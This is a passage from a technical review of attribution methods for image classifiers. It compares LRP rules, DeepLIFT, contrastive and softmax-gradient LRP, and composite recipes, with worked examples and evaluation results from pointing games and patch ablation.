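In a fully connected layer, every neuron can use every input, and Sixt and colleagues state that such layers meet the theorem's conditions. A neuron in a convolutional layer uses only a small window of the layer below. A 1×1 convolution combines only the channels at one position, so two neurons at different positions share no inputs. Their columns are therefore at right angles, and the theorem doesn't apply to the layer as a whole. It still applies separately at each position, where the relevance settles into a fixed pattern across the channels. The class can then affect how much relevance each position gets, but not which details stand out there.

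A 3×3 convolution also mixes neighbouring positions, so convergence gradually spreads across the image. Each layer lets relevance move one position in every direction, so larger grids need more layers. Relevance from opposite corners of a 7×7 grid can meet after three layers, while relevance from opposite edges of a grid 224 positions wide would need 112.

ResNet-50 has just one fully connected layer, at the end, but it still converges across the whole image because its last group of convolutions works on a 7×7 grid. The network also averages each channel over all 49 positions before the final layer. In the backward pass, the class determines only how much relevance each channel receives. The activations, which are the same for every class, determine how that relevance is spread over the positions.

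Skip connections slow this process down because they pass some relevance to the layer below without mixing it. If half the relevance in each layer of the three-neuron example took a skip connection, each layer would multiply the difference between A and B by 0.76 instead of 0.577. After 16 layers, the number of residual blocks in ResNet-50, still only 1.3% of the original difference would remain.

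### How much negative relevance is enough

Other rules can preserve information about the class because they have negative shares. The next table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the difference between the maps for A and B in one layer of the three-neuron example. When the factor is above 1, the part of the map that depends on the class grows relative to the part common to both classes.

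| Rule | Factor per layer |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3.61 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.08 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.32 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 2 | 1.00 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 10 | 0.67 |
| Positive-only | 0.58 |

In this example, LRP-gamma switches from one behaviour to the other at γ = 2, though the threshold will be different in other networks. The example shows that a rule can produce some negative relevance and still be insensitive to the class.

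The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 keeps A and B apart at any depth in the example, but it converged in the trained networks that Sixt and colleagues measured. Their theorem doesn't cover this rule because the rule's matrices contain negative entries, so the result is purely empirical. They also simulated chains of random matrices with different weights on the negative entries, and the chains converged for β below 4. They therefore included α = 5 and β = 4 in their measurements, and this setting converged less strongly on VGG-16.

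The width of the layers probably explains why the example behaves differently. Suppose every layer has n equally active neurons and weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. With α = 2 and β = 1, the shares average 1/n and have a standard deviation of about 3.8/n. Each input receives shares from n neurons, and their random deviations largely cancel, so each layer multiplies the difference between two classes by about 3.8/√n. This factor is 2.2 for three neurons, close to the value in the table, but 0.17 for 512. With α = 5 and β = 4, the factor is about 11.3/√n, which is 1.4 for 64 neurons and 0.5 for 512. Trained weights are not random, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they agree with the order in which the rules converged.

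Under LRP-0, the differences between classes don't average out as the layers widen, because each contribution's share is much larger than under the alpha-beta rule. The alpha-beta rule divides each contribution by the sum of all contributions with the same sign, which grows in proportion to n. LRP-0 divides by the neuron's total, which grows only as √n because positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

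LRP-0 did not converge in Sixt and colleagues' measurements. They attribute this to its equivalence to gradient times input and state that the gradient doesn't converge, but their theorem doesn't prove that claim about the gradient. Products of matrices with mixed signs can also approach rank 1, for example when the same matrix is multiplied repeatedly and one of its eigenvalues is larger in absolute value than all the others. Negative relevance allows class information to survive, but whether it does depends on the network.

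The positive-only rule can also give relevance to inputs that have no effect, as in the earlier example with two hidden neurons. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates this on a large network, VGG-19, in a setting where parts of the image have no connection to the output being explained. The experimenters added a layer with two neurons that both collect the activations from these parts, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel, so the network's function doesn't change. But the positive-only rule ignores the negative neuron and sends almost all the relevance through the positive one, into these disconnected parts of the image. If such a pair fed every class, it would shift every class's map towards the same irrelevant region.

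### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, but it lets them influence each other on the way back. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a completely black image for handwritten digits. The contributions of the inputs have to add up to the difference in the output:

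Σ_i C_i = t − t⁰,

where t is the output and t⁰ is its value for the reference. Dividing C_i by the change in input i gives a multiplier, which plays the role of a derivative for a finite change. Multipliers obey a chain rule, so one backward pass is enough to compute them.

Each neuron j has two multipliers, m_j⁺ for the contributions that raised its sum and m_j⁻ for those that lowered it. An input i that is above its reference value raised the sum through its positive weights and lowered it through its negative ones. Its multiplier is therefore

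m_i = Σ_j (w_ij⁺ m_j⁺ + w_ij⁻ m_j⁻).

Because w_ij⁻ is zero or negative, the second term can turn a positive multiplier into a negative one, so the method is not a product of non-negative matrices.

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule calculates the two multipliers from how much the positive and negative contributions each change a neuron's output. For each kind, it averages the change from adding it before the other kind and the change from adding it after. In the three-neuron example, each hidden neuron has positive contributions of 3 and negative contributions of −2 if the reference is zero. Adding the positive ones first raises the output from 0 to 3. Adding them last raises it from 0 to 1, because the ReLU has turned −2 into 0. Their average effect is 2. The negative ones have an effect of 0 if added first and −2 if added last, so their average effect is −1. Dividing each average effect by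 the corresponding contributions gives multipliers of 2/3 and 1/2.

After two layers, RevealCancel's map for class A is about (0.33, 4.67, −4), compared with (0, 8, −7) under LRP-0. Its map for class B has the same scores, each moved one place. Both methods give the two classes different maps, but RevealCancel produces smaller scores. The simpler Rescale rule uses the same multiplier for positive and negative contributions, and with a zero reference it reproduces the LRP-0 map in this example.

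Sixt and colleagues tested the role of the mixing by removing it. Their modified version passes positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The positive stream is a product of non-negative matrices. The negative stream is a product of matrices without positive entries, and multiplying two of those gives a matrix without negative entries, so both streams should converge. They did, and the modified version was among the fastest methods to converge, although numerical problems in the first layers of ResNet-50 pushed its cosine similarity to zero. This test is better evidence of the mixing's role than a comparison of LRP with DeepLIFT, because those two methods differ in several other ways.

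There is also direct evidence that DeepLIFT distinguishes between classes. Using images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted each pixel's score for a target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased up to 20% of the pixels, starting with those that most favoured the original, and measured how far the network's output shifted towards the target. Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule caused a larger shift than gradient times input, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. The researchers suggest that Guided Backpropagation did poorly because it discards negative gradients.

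The second test used artificial DNA sequences with inserted patterns to which two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind, so the correct answer was known. One output of the network had to detect the GATA1 pattern and another the TAL1 pattern. A faithful method should give the TAL1 pattern little credit for the GATA1 output, but Guided Backpropagation times the input gave it positive scores. DeepLIFT avoided this error, though its scores depend on a reference that the user has to choose.

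### ReLU masks and pooling switches

Gu and colleagues had proposed a different explanation two years before the theorem. A ReLU mask records which neurons were active in the forward pass, and a pooling switch records which input was largest in each max-pooling window. LRP uses both in the backward pass, and neither depends on the class being explained. Inactive neurons and inputs that were not the largest in their window never receive relevance. Gu and colleagues concluded that the same neurons receive relevance for every class and that masks and switches determine the pattern in the map.

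Mahendran and Vedaldi studied networks that run in reverse, from the output to the image. In such a network, a reversed pooling layer needs the switches from the forward pass to put each value in the right place. Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to LRP.

Masks and switches explain why the maps for all classes are blank in the same places, but two maps can cover the same pixels and still have very different scores. Gu and colleagues write that the values for two classes "may be slightly different", but do not explain why the differences should be slight. In the three-neuron example, every neuron is active and there is no pooling, so the masks and switches remove nothing. The positive-only maps still collapse, while the LRP-0 maps do not.

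Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation in a single sentence, but an earlier experiment supports their rejection. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel gave VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the predicted class and for randomly chosen classes. They compared the following methods.

| Method | Uses forward ReLU masks | Discards negative values on the way back | Map changes with the class |
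|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | No | Greatly |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| DeconvNet | No | Yes | Hardly |

DeconvNet, an older method, ignores the forward masks, but all three methods use the pooling switches. The map loses its class information when a method discards negative values, whether or not the method uses the masks.

Gu and colleagues list the plain gradient among the methods that ignore the class, which contradicts this result. The disagreement may come from comparing different properties of the maps. Two maps can cover the same areas, as the LRP-0 maps for a cat and a dog did, but arrange their positive and negative scores differently. Masks and switches could well explain why the areas are the same.

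### Alignment with the input

Nie and colleagues also explained why Guided Backpropagation ignores the class. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and a very large number of filters. A filter responds to a patch of the image if its weights point roughly in the same direction as the patch. The filters that respond point in many directions, but on average they point towards the patch. Guided Backpropagation adds up the responding filters with a positive connection to the chosen class. The sum therefore resembles the patch, and the whole map resembles the image.

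Choosing another class selects another random half of the responding filters, whose average is nearly the same. The gradient also includes the filters with negative connections to the class, which cancel the resemblance to the patch and leave noise that depends on the class. According to Nie and colleagues, averaging about a thousand responding filters with 27 weights each is enough for an error below 0.1, so layers of realistic width come close to this result.

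Zheng and colleagues extended the argument to the positive-only rule. They defined a family of backward rules that delete terms from the gradient calculation to bring the result closer to the layer's activations, as measured by their inner product. Guided Backpropagation belongs to this family, and so does the positive-only rule without the normalisation of the shares and the final multiplication by the input. They proved that, for one hidden layer, the result approaches the input if there are enough neurons and the random weights favour no direction.

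A second theorem extends this towards deep networks. If the relevance arriving at a hidden layer resembles that layer's activations, the relevance one layer down resembles the input at least as closely as it would for random relevance. The theorem assumes that the hidden neurons' weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. Under these conditions, each layer would preserve the resemblance as relevance passes down the network.

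Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by replacing the gradient with one of these rules in more and more layers, starting at the output. The cosine similarity between the resulting map and the input image rose steadily. It rose less in the trained network than in one with random weights, where the conditions of the second theorem nearly hold. In the trained network, the map of a bird kept the bird's outline but lost the leaves and branches behind it. The theory therefore predicts the maps of random networks better than those of trained networks, which most users want to explain.

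They also tried to show that their account predicts the behaviour of these methods better than convergence to a rank-1 matrix does. As they read it, the theorem of Sixt and colleagues implies that no change to the upper layers can affect the map. Replacing the upper-layer weights with random ones changed the maps little. But when they instead set most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers (about ten out of 4,096), the maps lost much of their content.

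This result shows that the upper layers can matter, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem excludes columns of zeros and columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights tends to produce both. Convolutional layers also converge only partly across positions, so concentrating relevance on a few neurons near the output can still change which parts of the image receive it.

Zheng and colleagues also tested Binder and colleagues' 2022 proposal that large activations survive randomisation and keep the map stable. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of the active neurons in a layer. The two resulting maps differed for lower layers but were the same for higher layers. This counts against large activations as the cause of the positive-only rule's stability. But a nearly rank-1 matrix would produce the same result, since it turns any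 starting relevance into the same map. The experiment therefore doesn't favour alignment over convergence.

The table summarises which findings each account can explain.

| Finding | Masks and switches | Convergence to rank 1 | Alignment with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only maps hardly change with the class | Only where they are blank | Yes | Yes, for random weights |
| Gradient maps change with the class | No | Consistent, but not proved | Yes, for random weights |
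| Guided Backpropagation hardly changes with the class | No | Not covered, as the method is nonlinear | Yes |
| DeepLIFT converges without mixing of signs | No | Yes | Not addressed |
| The shared map resembles the image | Partly | Not addressed | Yes |

The maps for all classes can converge on one map that also aligns with the input. Both occur in the three-neuron example, where the input is (1, 1, 1). The positive-only map for class A has a cosine similarity with the input of 0.77 after one layer, 0.988 after four and 0.9998 after eight. Under LRP-0, the similarity is 0.004 after four layers. The positive-only agreement is unusually close because the network is symmetric and all its inputs are equal. In a trained image network, the shared map can differ from the photograph, as it did when the branches behind the bird disappeared.

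## Contrastive versions of LRP

Under the positive-only rule, the part that all classes share dominates every map, so an obvious fix is to subtract it. Because LRP is linear in its starting relevance, this takes only one backward pass, starting with positive relevance on the target class and negative relevance on its competitors.

The contrastive methods differ in what they subtract. They produce clearly better maps for photographs with several objects, but they still use the positive-only rule below the top layer.

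### Negated weights in the last layer

Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea together with Excitation Backprop. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, their ordinary map for "elephant" also marked the zebra. They therefore gave each output neuron an imaginary dual neuron, which has the same weights multiplied by −1. The dual of "elephant" is a detector for "non-elephant". Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts the dual's map from the map for the class:

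R = Z_1 Z_2 ⋯ Z_(n−1) (p − q).

The vector p holds the shares that the class's neuron gives to the inputs that excite it. The vector q holds the shares that the dual gives to the inputs that excite it, which are the ones that inhibit the class. Each vector's entries sum to 1, so the entries of p − q sum to 0. At the end, the method replaces negative scores with zero.

For class A in the three-neuron example, the top neuron has weights 2, 1 and −2. This gives p = (2/3, 1/3, 0) and q = (0, 0, 1), with a difference of (2/3, 1/3, −1). The alpha-beta rule would give the same scores with α = β = 1, but it requires α − β = 1. The method thus restores negative evidence in the top layer and discards it in all other layers.

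### Two forms of contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to LRP and tried two ways of representing "non-zebra". The first, CLRP1, uses the other classes that the network already has. If the target t has logit S and there are N classes, the starting relevance is

R_t = S and R_n = −S/(N − 1) for every other class n.

In its first form, contrastive LRP starts from (2, −1, −1) when the target logit is 2 and there are two other classes. The second form, CLRP2, negates the last layer's weights, as Zhang and colleagues do, but gives both the class and its dual a relevance of S. Both forms propagate relevance down to the pixels and keep only the positive part of the difference.

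Sixt and colleagues define contrastive LRP slightly differently. They let the other classes keep their own logits and divide each of the two maps by its sum before subtracting. The totals still cancel, but classes with larger logits count for more.

CLRP2 also works for hidden neurons, for which the remaining neurons in the layer are not a sensible opposite. Gu and colleagues took an image that VGG-16 classified as a toyshop and explained eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer. LRP gave all eight almost the same map. With CLRP2, three of the maps centred on a toy lion, a gorilla and a monkey, and others on a panda or the eye of an elephant. Covering the patch marked for a neuron usually reduced that neuron's activation more than the others'. However, many other active neurons shared the same map, so CLRP2 did not separate all of them.

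### Penalties that depend on the probability

Contrastive LRP penalises every other class equally. If a network with a thousand classes gives "zebra" a logit of 12, then "elephant" and "sofa" each start with a relevance of −0.012, even when the image also contains an elephant. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) shows with a toy network that equal penalties can assign relevance to the wrong input. In its example, a hidden neuron strongly supports the target, but the penalties from two other classes cancel the neuron's relevance completely.

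Their softmax-gradient LRP starts from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each logit:

R_t = p_t (1 − p_t) and R_n = −p_t p_n for every other class n.

These numbers also add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. But a strong competitor now gets a large penalty and an absent class gets almost none. The table compares the starting relevances for logits of 2, 1.31 and 0.21, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

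| Method | Target | Second class | Third class | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LRP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Contrastive LRP (CLRP1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0 |

On VGG-16, softmax-gradient LRP removed competing objects more thoroughly than contrastive LRP did. In a picture labelled "spider web", it removed almost the whole spider. It also worked better on birds, for which ImageNet has about 60 classes.

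### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, give a more general reason for such weights. In a linear model, adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes the feature's contribution to each logit but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An explanation of a single logit can therefore change arbitrarily even though the model's predictions stay the same. Explanations of differences between logits are unaffected, because the added amount cancels.

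They propose subtracting the other classes' maps in proportion to how probable those classes are:

R(t) − Σ_(s≠t) α_s R(s), with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t).

In the example, α is 0.75 for the second class and 0.25 for the third, the same proportions as in the softmax-gradient start. For gradient-based methods, the result provably equals an explanation of the probability p_t, up to a scale factor.

Wang and Wang nevertheless consider softmax-gradient LRP insufficiently justified, because it uses the softmax gradient only as a starting relevance. LRP-0 divides the relevance of output neuron n by its logit z_n, so to get gradient times input for the probability, one would have to start from z_n · ∂p_t/∂z_n. In the example, these starting values are (0.48, −0.24, −0.01), which add up to 0.23 rather than zero. Softmax-gradient LRP leaves out the factor z_n, so it does not explain the probability exactly,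 even under LRP-0.

Their objection to equal penalties depends more on the method. With Grad-CAM on a dataset of 200 bird species, subtracting the average of the other 199 maps changed almost nothing, because positive and negative values in those maps cancelled out. Under the positive-only rule, contrastive LRP gives the other classes a combined relevance of exactly −S. Their maps all have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the subtraction removes nearly the target class's entire map.

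To test the weights, Wang and Wang selected bird photographs for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the pixels that counted in favour of this class, then measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. The share rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the weighted version. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code, and the share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 and 0.759 respectively. They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, as their own had much larger negative areas.

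Another experiment, which Eriksson and colleagues also reproduced, made small changes to the pixels following the sign of the gradient. Changes based on the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, whereas changes based on the plain gradient mainly raised the logit. This supports the claim that the two kinds of map explain different quantities. But all these experiments used gradients, which already differ between classes, so they do not show that the same weights can recover class information after the positive-only rule has removed it.

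### The pointing game

Comparing maps for two classes is a poor test of contrastive methods, since they can pass it by construction. In the zebra photograph from the first section, "zebra" and "elephant" have probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. To explain the zebra, softmax-gradient LRP starts from about 0.045 on "zebra" and −0.045 on "elephant", and it reverses the signs to explain the elephant. Under any linear rule, each map is therefore the negative of the other, so their highest-scoring pixels never overlap, whether or not those pixels are on the right animals. In their review of evaluation methods, Dembinsky and colleagues list this kind of comparison as a measure of plausibility, which is how much sense an explanation makes to people.

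Zhang and colleagues instead tested the maps with a pointing game. It takes the highest-scoring point in the map for a class and counts a hit if that point lies on or within 15 pixels of an object of that class. The accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. They used two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another class is present.

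| Photographs | Centre of the image | VGG-16, plain | VGG-16, contrastive | GoogLeNet, plain | GoogLeNet, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, all | 69.5% | 76.9% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| VOC, difficult | 42.6% | 55.1% | 66.8% | 60.4% | 72.3% |
| COCO, all | 27.7% | 39.5% | 49.6% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
| COCO, difficult | 19.4% | 32.5% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 48.3% |

The contrastive maps did better in every test. On VOC, the gain was much larger for the difficult photographs, where a map that marks the most prominent object is usually wrong. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on the full VOC set, so the results for the difficult subset are more informative.

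The subtraction works only if the two maps have comparable totals. On the difficult VOC photographs, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 41.6% without the normalisation that makes each neuron's shares add up to 1. For maps of gradient magnitude, the subtraction gives zero everywhere, because a class and its dual have the same map.

Contrastive maps are worse at covering whole objects. When Zhang and colleagues used them to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, 57.0% of the boxes were wrong, compared with 38.7% for plain Excitation Backprop. The contrastive map usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object. When they matched phrases to regions of an image, contrastive maps made the top-ranked region correct more often for small regions (21.2% compared with 15.0%), but less often overall (26.2% compared with 28.5%).

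Zhang and colleagues also show two typical failures, in which the map marks a faucet instead of a sink and ski poles instead of skis. They attribute the first to how often faucets and sinks appear together. If the network recognises sinks by their faucets, the map is a correct explanation, but the pointing game still counts it as a miss. The game measures whether a map finds the object, which is only indirect evidence of what the network used.

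Gu and colleagues made the pointing game stricter because pointing at the centre of the image also works well on ImageNet. They keep the highest-scoring pixels that account for a chosen percentage of the map's total, and count a hit only if all of these pixels lie inside the object's box. On 50,000 images, both forms of contrastive LRP clearly beat LRP with AlexNet and VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation outperformed both on VGG-16 when only a few pixels were kept.

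In another variant of the test, Iwana and colleagues measured the percentage of positive pixels inside the box. Softmax-gradient LRP scored higher than the other LRP versions. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, was more accurate than softmax-gradient LRP when they kept less than 67% of the positive pixels, and less accurate above that.

### Covering the highest-scoring patch

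Patch ablation tests whether the network relies on the region a map highlights. Gu and colleagues computed a map for the correct class of each image, replaced a patch of 9 × 9 pixels around the map's highest value with average values from the dataset, and measured how far the activation of the class's output neuron dropped.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
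| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

The contrastive forms improved on LRP by 25% to 29% with AlexNet, but by only 4% to 5% with VGG-16. Gu and colleagues take a larger drop to mean that a method discriminates better between classes. The VGG-16 results contradict this, since Guided Backpropagation had the largest drop even though its maps hardly change with the class. Any map that marks the main object scores well on this test, as it does on other occlusion tests that follow a single class.

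Iwana and colleagues recognised this weakness and repeated the test with the second most probable class as the target, which often belongs to a less prominent object. They covered the point each method marked with patches from 1 to 9 pixels wide and measured the change in that class's probability. Softmax-gradient LRP caused the largest drop at every size, and contrastive LRP beat Guided Grad-CAM. Covering the point that plain LRP marked made the second class more probable, probably because the point was on the object of the most probable class. Covering a random point also made the second class more probable.

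This is the best evidence in these papers that the contrastive maps highlight evidence for a particular class. However, using probabilities favours them. If a patch lowers the zebra logit from 12 to 11, the elephant's probability rises from 0.047 to 0.119 although its logit has not changed. Plain LRP explains the logit, so measuring the drop in the logit as well would make the comparison fairer.

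Both groups also report failures. Gu and colleagues found that the contrastive maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense, and that similar classes still received similar maps. They left GoogLeNet out of their measurements because the zeros added around the edges of its layers distorted the maps. Iwana and colleagues found that both softmax-gradient LRP and contrastive LRP did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it, as with chocolate sauce on a dessert, because the penalties from other classes outweighed the target.

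### What is left after convergence

Sixt and colleagues accept that these methods increase class sensitivity, but object that the underlying convergence remains. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, for example, changes only the final layer. They argue that the maps would become insensitive to the class again if a network had more fully connected layers below the final one.

Let C again be the product of the layers' matrices, and v the starting relevance. If C is exactly rank-1 and every layer conserves relevance, all the columns of C are the same map c, and

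C v = Σ_n v_n c = (Σ_n v_n) · c.

Contrastive versions start from a vector v whose entries sum to zero (Σ_n v_n = 0), so the map is zero everywhere. The same argument applies to contrastive Excitation Backprop in the layers below the top layer, with p − q in place of v.

Real networks have not converged completely. We can write C as a matrix whose columns all equal c, plus a remainder E:

C = c 1ᵀ + E, and therefore C v = E v.

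The vector 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The shared map c no longer appears in the result, as intended, but the contrastive map now contains only what has not yet converged. This remainder shrinks as the network gets deeper, though rescaling for display hides the change. Sixt and colleagues compare the output of contrastive LRP to the difference between their maps for a cat and a dog, which was far too small to see before rescaling.

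The cancellation also requires relevance to be conserved. If positive biases absorb some of it, the columns of a rank-1 matrix can have different sums γ_n, and the result is (Σ_n γ_n v_n) · c. This is a faint copy of the shared map, and after rescaling it would look like evidence for the target. Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving biases out of the backward pass.

Even a small remainder can preserve where each class's relevance lies, because convolutional layers converge faster within each position than between positions. That is enough to separate a zebra from an elephant standing beside it, but the remainder is less likely to preserve the details that distinguish two similar species. This would explain why the contrastive maps work well on zebras and elephants but less well on similar classes.

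### A contrastive map with the wrong sign

The three-neuron example shows that a map can depend on the class and still be wrong. All three logits are 1, so contrastive LRP starts from (1, −0.5, −0.5) for class A. After four layers of the positive-only rule, the map is (−4.5, 9, −4.5)/81. Softmax-gradient LRP gives the same map up to scale because the three probabilities are equal. From the same starting values, LRP-0 gives (−168.5, 73, 95.5).

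The methods give different results for input 3. To find out which is right, we can set one input at a time to zero, run the network again, and see how A's lead changes, where the lead is A's logit minus the average of the other two. The lead is zero when all inputs are 1. Setting input 3 to zero changes the logits for A, B and C to −12, 0 and 30, so the lead falls by 27.

| Quantity for class A | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
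|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive LRP, positive-only | −0.056 | 0.111 | −0.056 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | −0.148 | 0.185 | −0.037 |
| LRP-0 with a contrastive start | −168.5 | 73 | 95.5 |
| Fall in A's lead when the input is set to 0 | −36 | 9 | 27 |

Input 3 supports A most strongly, but both contrastive methods that use the positive-only rule give it a negative score. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only input 2 in the map. LRP-0 gives every input the right sign and ranks the inputs correctly, although its scores are much too large.

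The positive-only contrast for B is the same map shifted by one place. The subtraction therefore made the maps different enough to pass a class-swap test, but it did not make them correct. A three-neuron network is too small to show how often this happens in image classifiers, but it demonstrates that class sensitivity alone doesn't prove a contrastive map is accurate.

### Contrast in class activation maps

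Some later methods use a contrast only to decide which channels of a convolutional layer matter. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, start from the relevance of CLRP1 and propagate it with the positive-only rule down to a chosen layer. They then add up the relevance in each channel k and use the total as a weight for that channel's activations A_k:

α_k = Σ_(x,y) R_k(x,y), map = Σ_k α_k A_k.

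The relevance is a single number per channel, so the spatial pattern comes entirely from the activations. The method can therefore separate two animals only if some channels respond more to one than to the other.

Relevance-CAM helped most in the early layers of ResNet-50, where gradients are noisy. Lee and colleagues kept the highest-scoring half of each image and measured the average percentage drop in the class's probability, so a smaller drop is better. For the second of the network's four groups of layers, the drop was 39% with Relevance-CAM and 75% with Grad-CAM. For the last group, the drops were about 22% and 23%. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM's maps for the two classes marked different animals even in the first group.

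The contrastive starting relevance sums to zero, so with full conservation the channel weights do too, and they would all be zero if the layers above had converged completely. After passing through most of ResNet-50, the relevance still contained enough information to tell the two animals apart, which is some evidence against this worst case. But the measurements used only correctly classified images with the correct class as the target, so they didn't test class sensitivity, and the evidence for it comes only from pictures.

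One of those pictures, of a magpie sitting on a bar, is hard to interpret. The maps from the last two groups marked only the bird, while the maps from the first two also marked the bar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early layers treat the bar as part of the class because magpies in ImageNet often sit on branches. Alternatively, the channel weights may have become less specific after more layers of the positive-only rule. Covering the bar and measuring the magpie logit would show whether the network uses the bar, but not which layers use it.

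CASE, the 2025 method by Williamson and colleagues, avoids LRP rules altogether. It takes the gradient g of the target's logit with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations, and the average gradient h of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes the part of g that points in the direction of h:

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h.

The amount it subtracts thus depends on how similar the gradients are, whereas contrastive LRP always subtracts as much relevance as it adds. The competing classes come from a table of the network's errors on a validation set. They are the same for every image of a class, so they may not include an unusual competitor, such as an elephant beside a zebra.

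If g and h are almost parallel, little of g remains. Williamson and colleagues checked for this by dividing the length of the remainder by the length of g. None of their 4,774 maps had a ratio below one in a million, or even below one in ten thousand. This rules out empty maps, but not maps that are mostly noise. In the three-neuron example, the positive-only maps for A and B are practically identical after 16 layers, yet removing B's direction from A's map leaves a ratio of about 0.0004, which would pass both limits.

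## Using different rules in different layers

Composite LRP uses different rules in different layers, with LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon near the output and smoother rules near the pixels. Relevance still starts from a single logit, and one backward pass is enough. Contrastive methods instead change the relevance that enters the network at the top and keep the positive-only rule in the layers below.

### The usual recipe

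Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a recipe that LRP users had settled on by 2019, mainly because the maps looked better. It suits networks with a stack of convolutional layers followed by a few dense (fully connected) ones:

- The dense layers use LRP-0, or LRP-epsilon with a very small ε.
- The convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or α = 2. Some later versions use LRP-gamma.
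- The layer at the pixels uses the flat rule or the bounded-input rule.

Dense layers mix relevance most thoroughly, so the positive-only rule would quickly give all classes the same pattern there, whereas LRP-0 keeps the evidence against a class. VGG-16 has only three dense layers, so LRP-0 scores have few layers in which to grow large and noisy. Most of the network's layers are convolutional, and in those the noise from LRP-0 is the bigger problem. At the input, LRP-0 would give no relevance to pixels with a value of zero. The flat and bounded-input rules avoid this.

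Extending the flat rule upwards from the pixels makes the map coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph, using the flat rule in no layer, in the three lowest convolutional layers, and in all the convolutional and pooling layers. The maps for the two animals differed in all three versions. In the last version, only the dense layers can have caused the difference, because the flat rule ignores both weights and activations.

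Recipes vary. In the VGG-16 composite from their randomisation experiment, Binder and colleagues decreased γ exponentially from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and used the bounded-input rule at the pixels. In a TU Berlin tutorial, LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma are special cases of one formula, so a program needs only a value of γ and ε for each layer. Sarpong and Commey consider composites more faithful than any single rule, but they assign LRP-gamma to the upper layers. In a network like VGG-16, that would weaken the negative evidence in the layers where the usual recipe preserves it.

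### Relevance inside the object's box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether the recipe helps. Their score is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box around an object of the target class:

μ = R_in / R_tot,

where R_in is the positive relevance inside the box and R_tot is the positive relevance in the whole image. Large objects make a high share easy to reach, so a second version adjusts for size:

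μ_w = μ · S_tot / S_in,

where S_tot and S_in are the areas of the image and the box. If a box covers a fifth of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and μ_w is 3. A uniform map always has a μ_w of 1.

They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, where an image can have several labelled classes, which gave about 15,000 pairs of an image and a class. The target was always the correct class, whatever the network had predicted.

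The score is based on the assumption that the networks rely on the object and not on its surroundings. To check this, the experimenters replaced either the object or the background with average colours. Replacing the object lowered the logit more than replacing the background, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, though a network may still use the background in particular images.

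| Method | VOC, μ | VOC, μ_w | ImageNet, μ | ImageNet, μ_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.470 | 1.943 | 0.710 | 1.640 |
| Positive-only throughout | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
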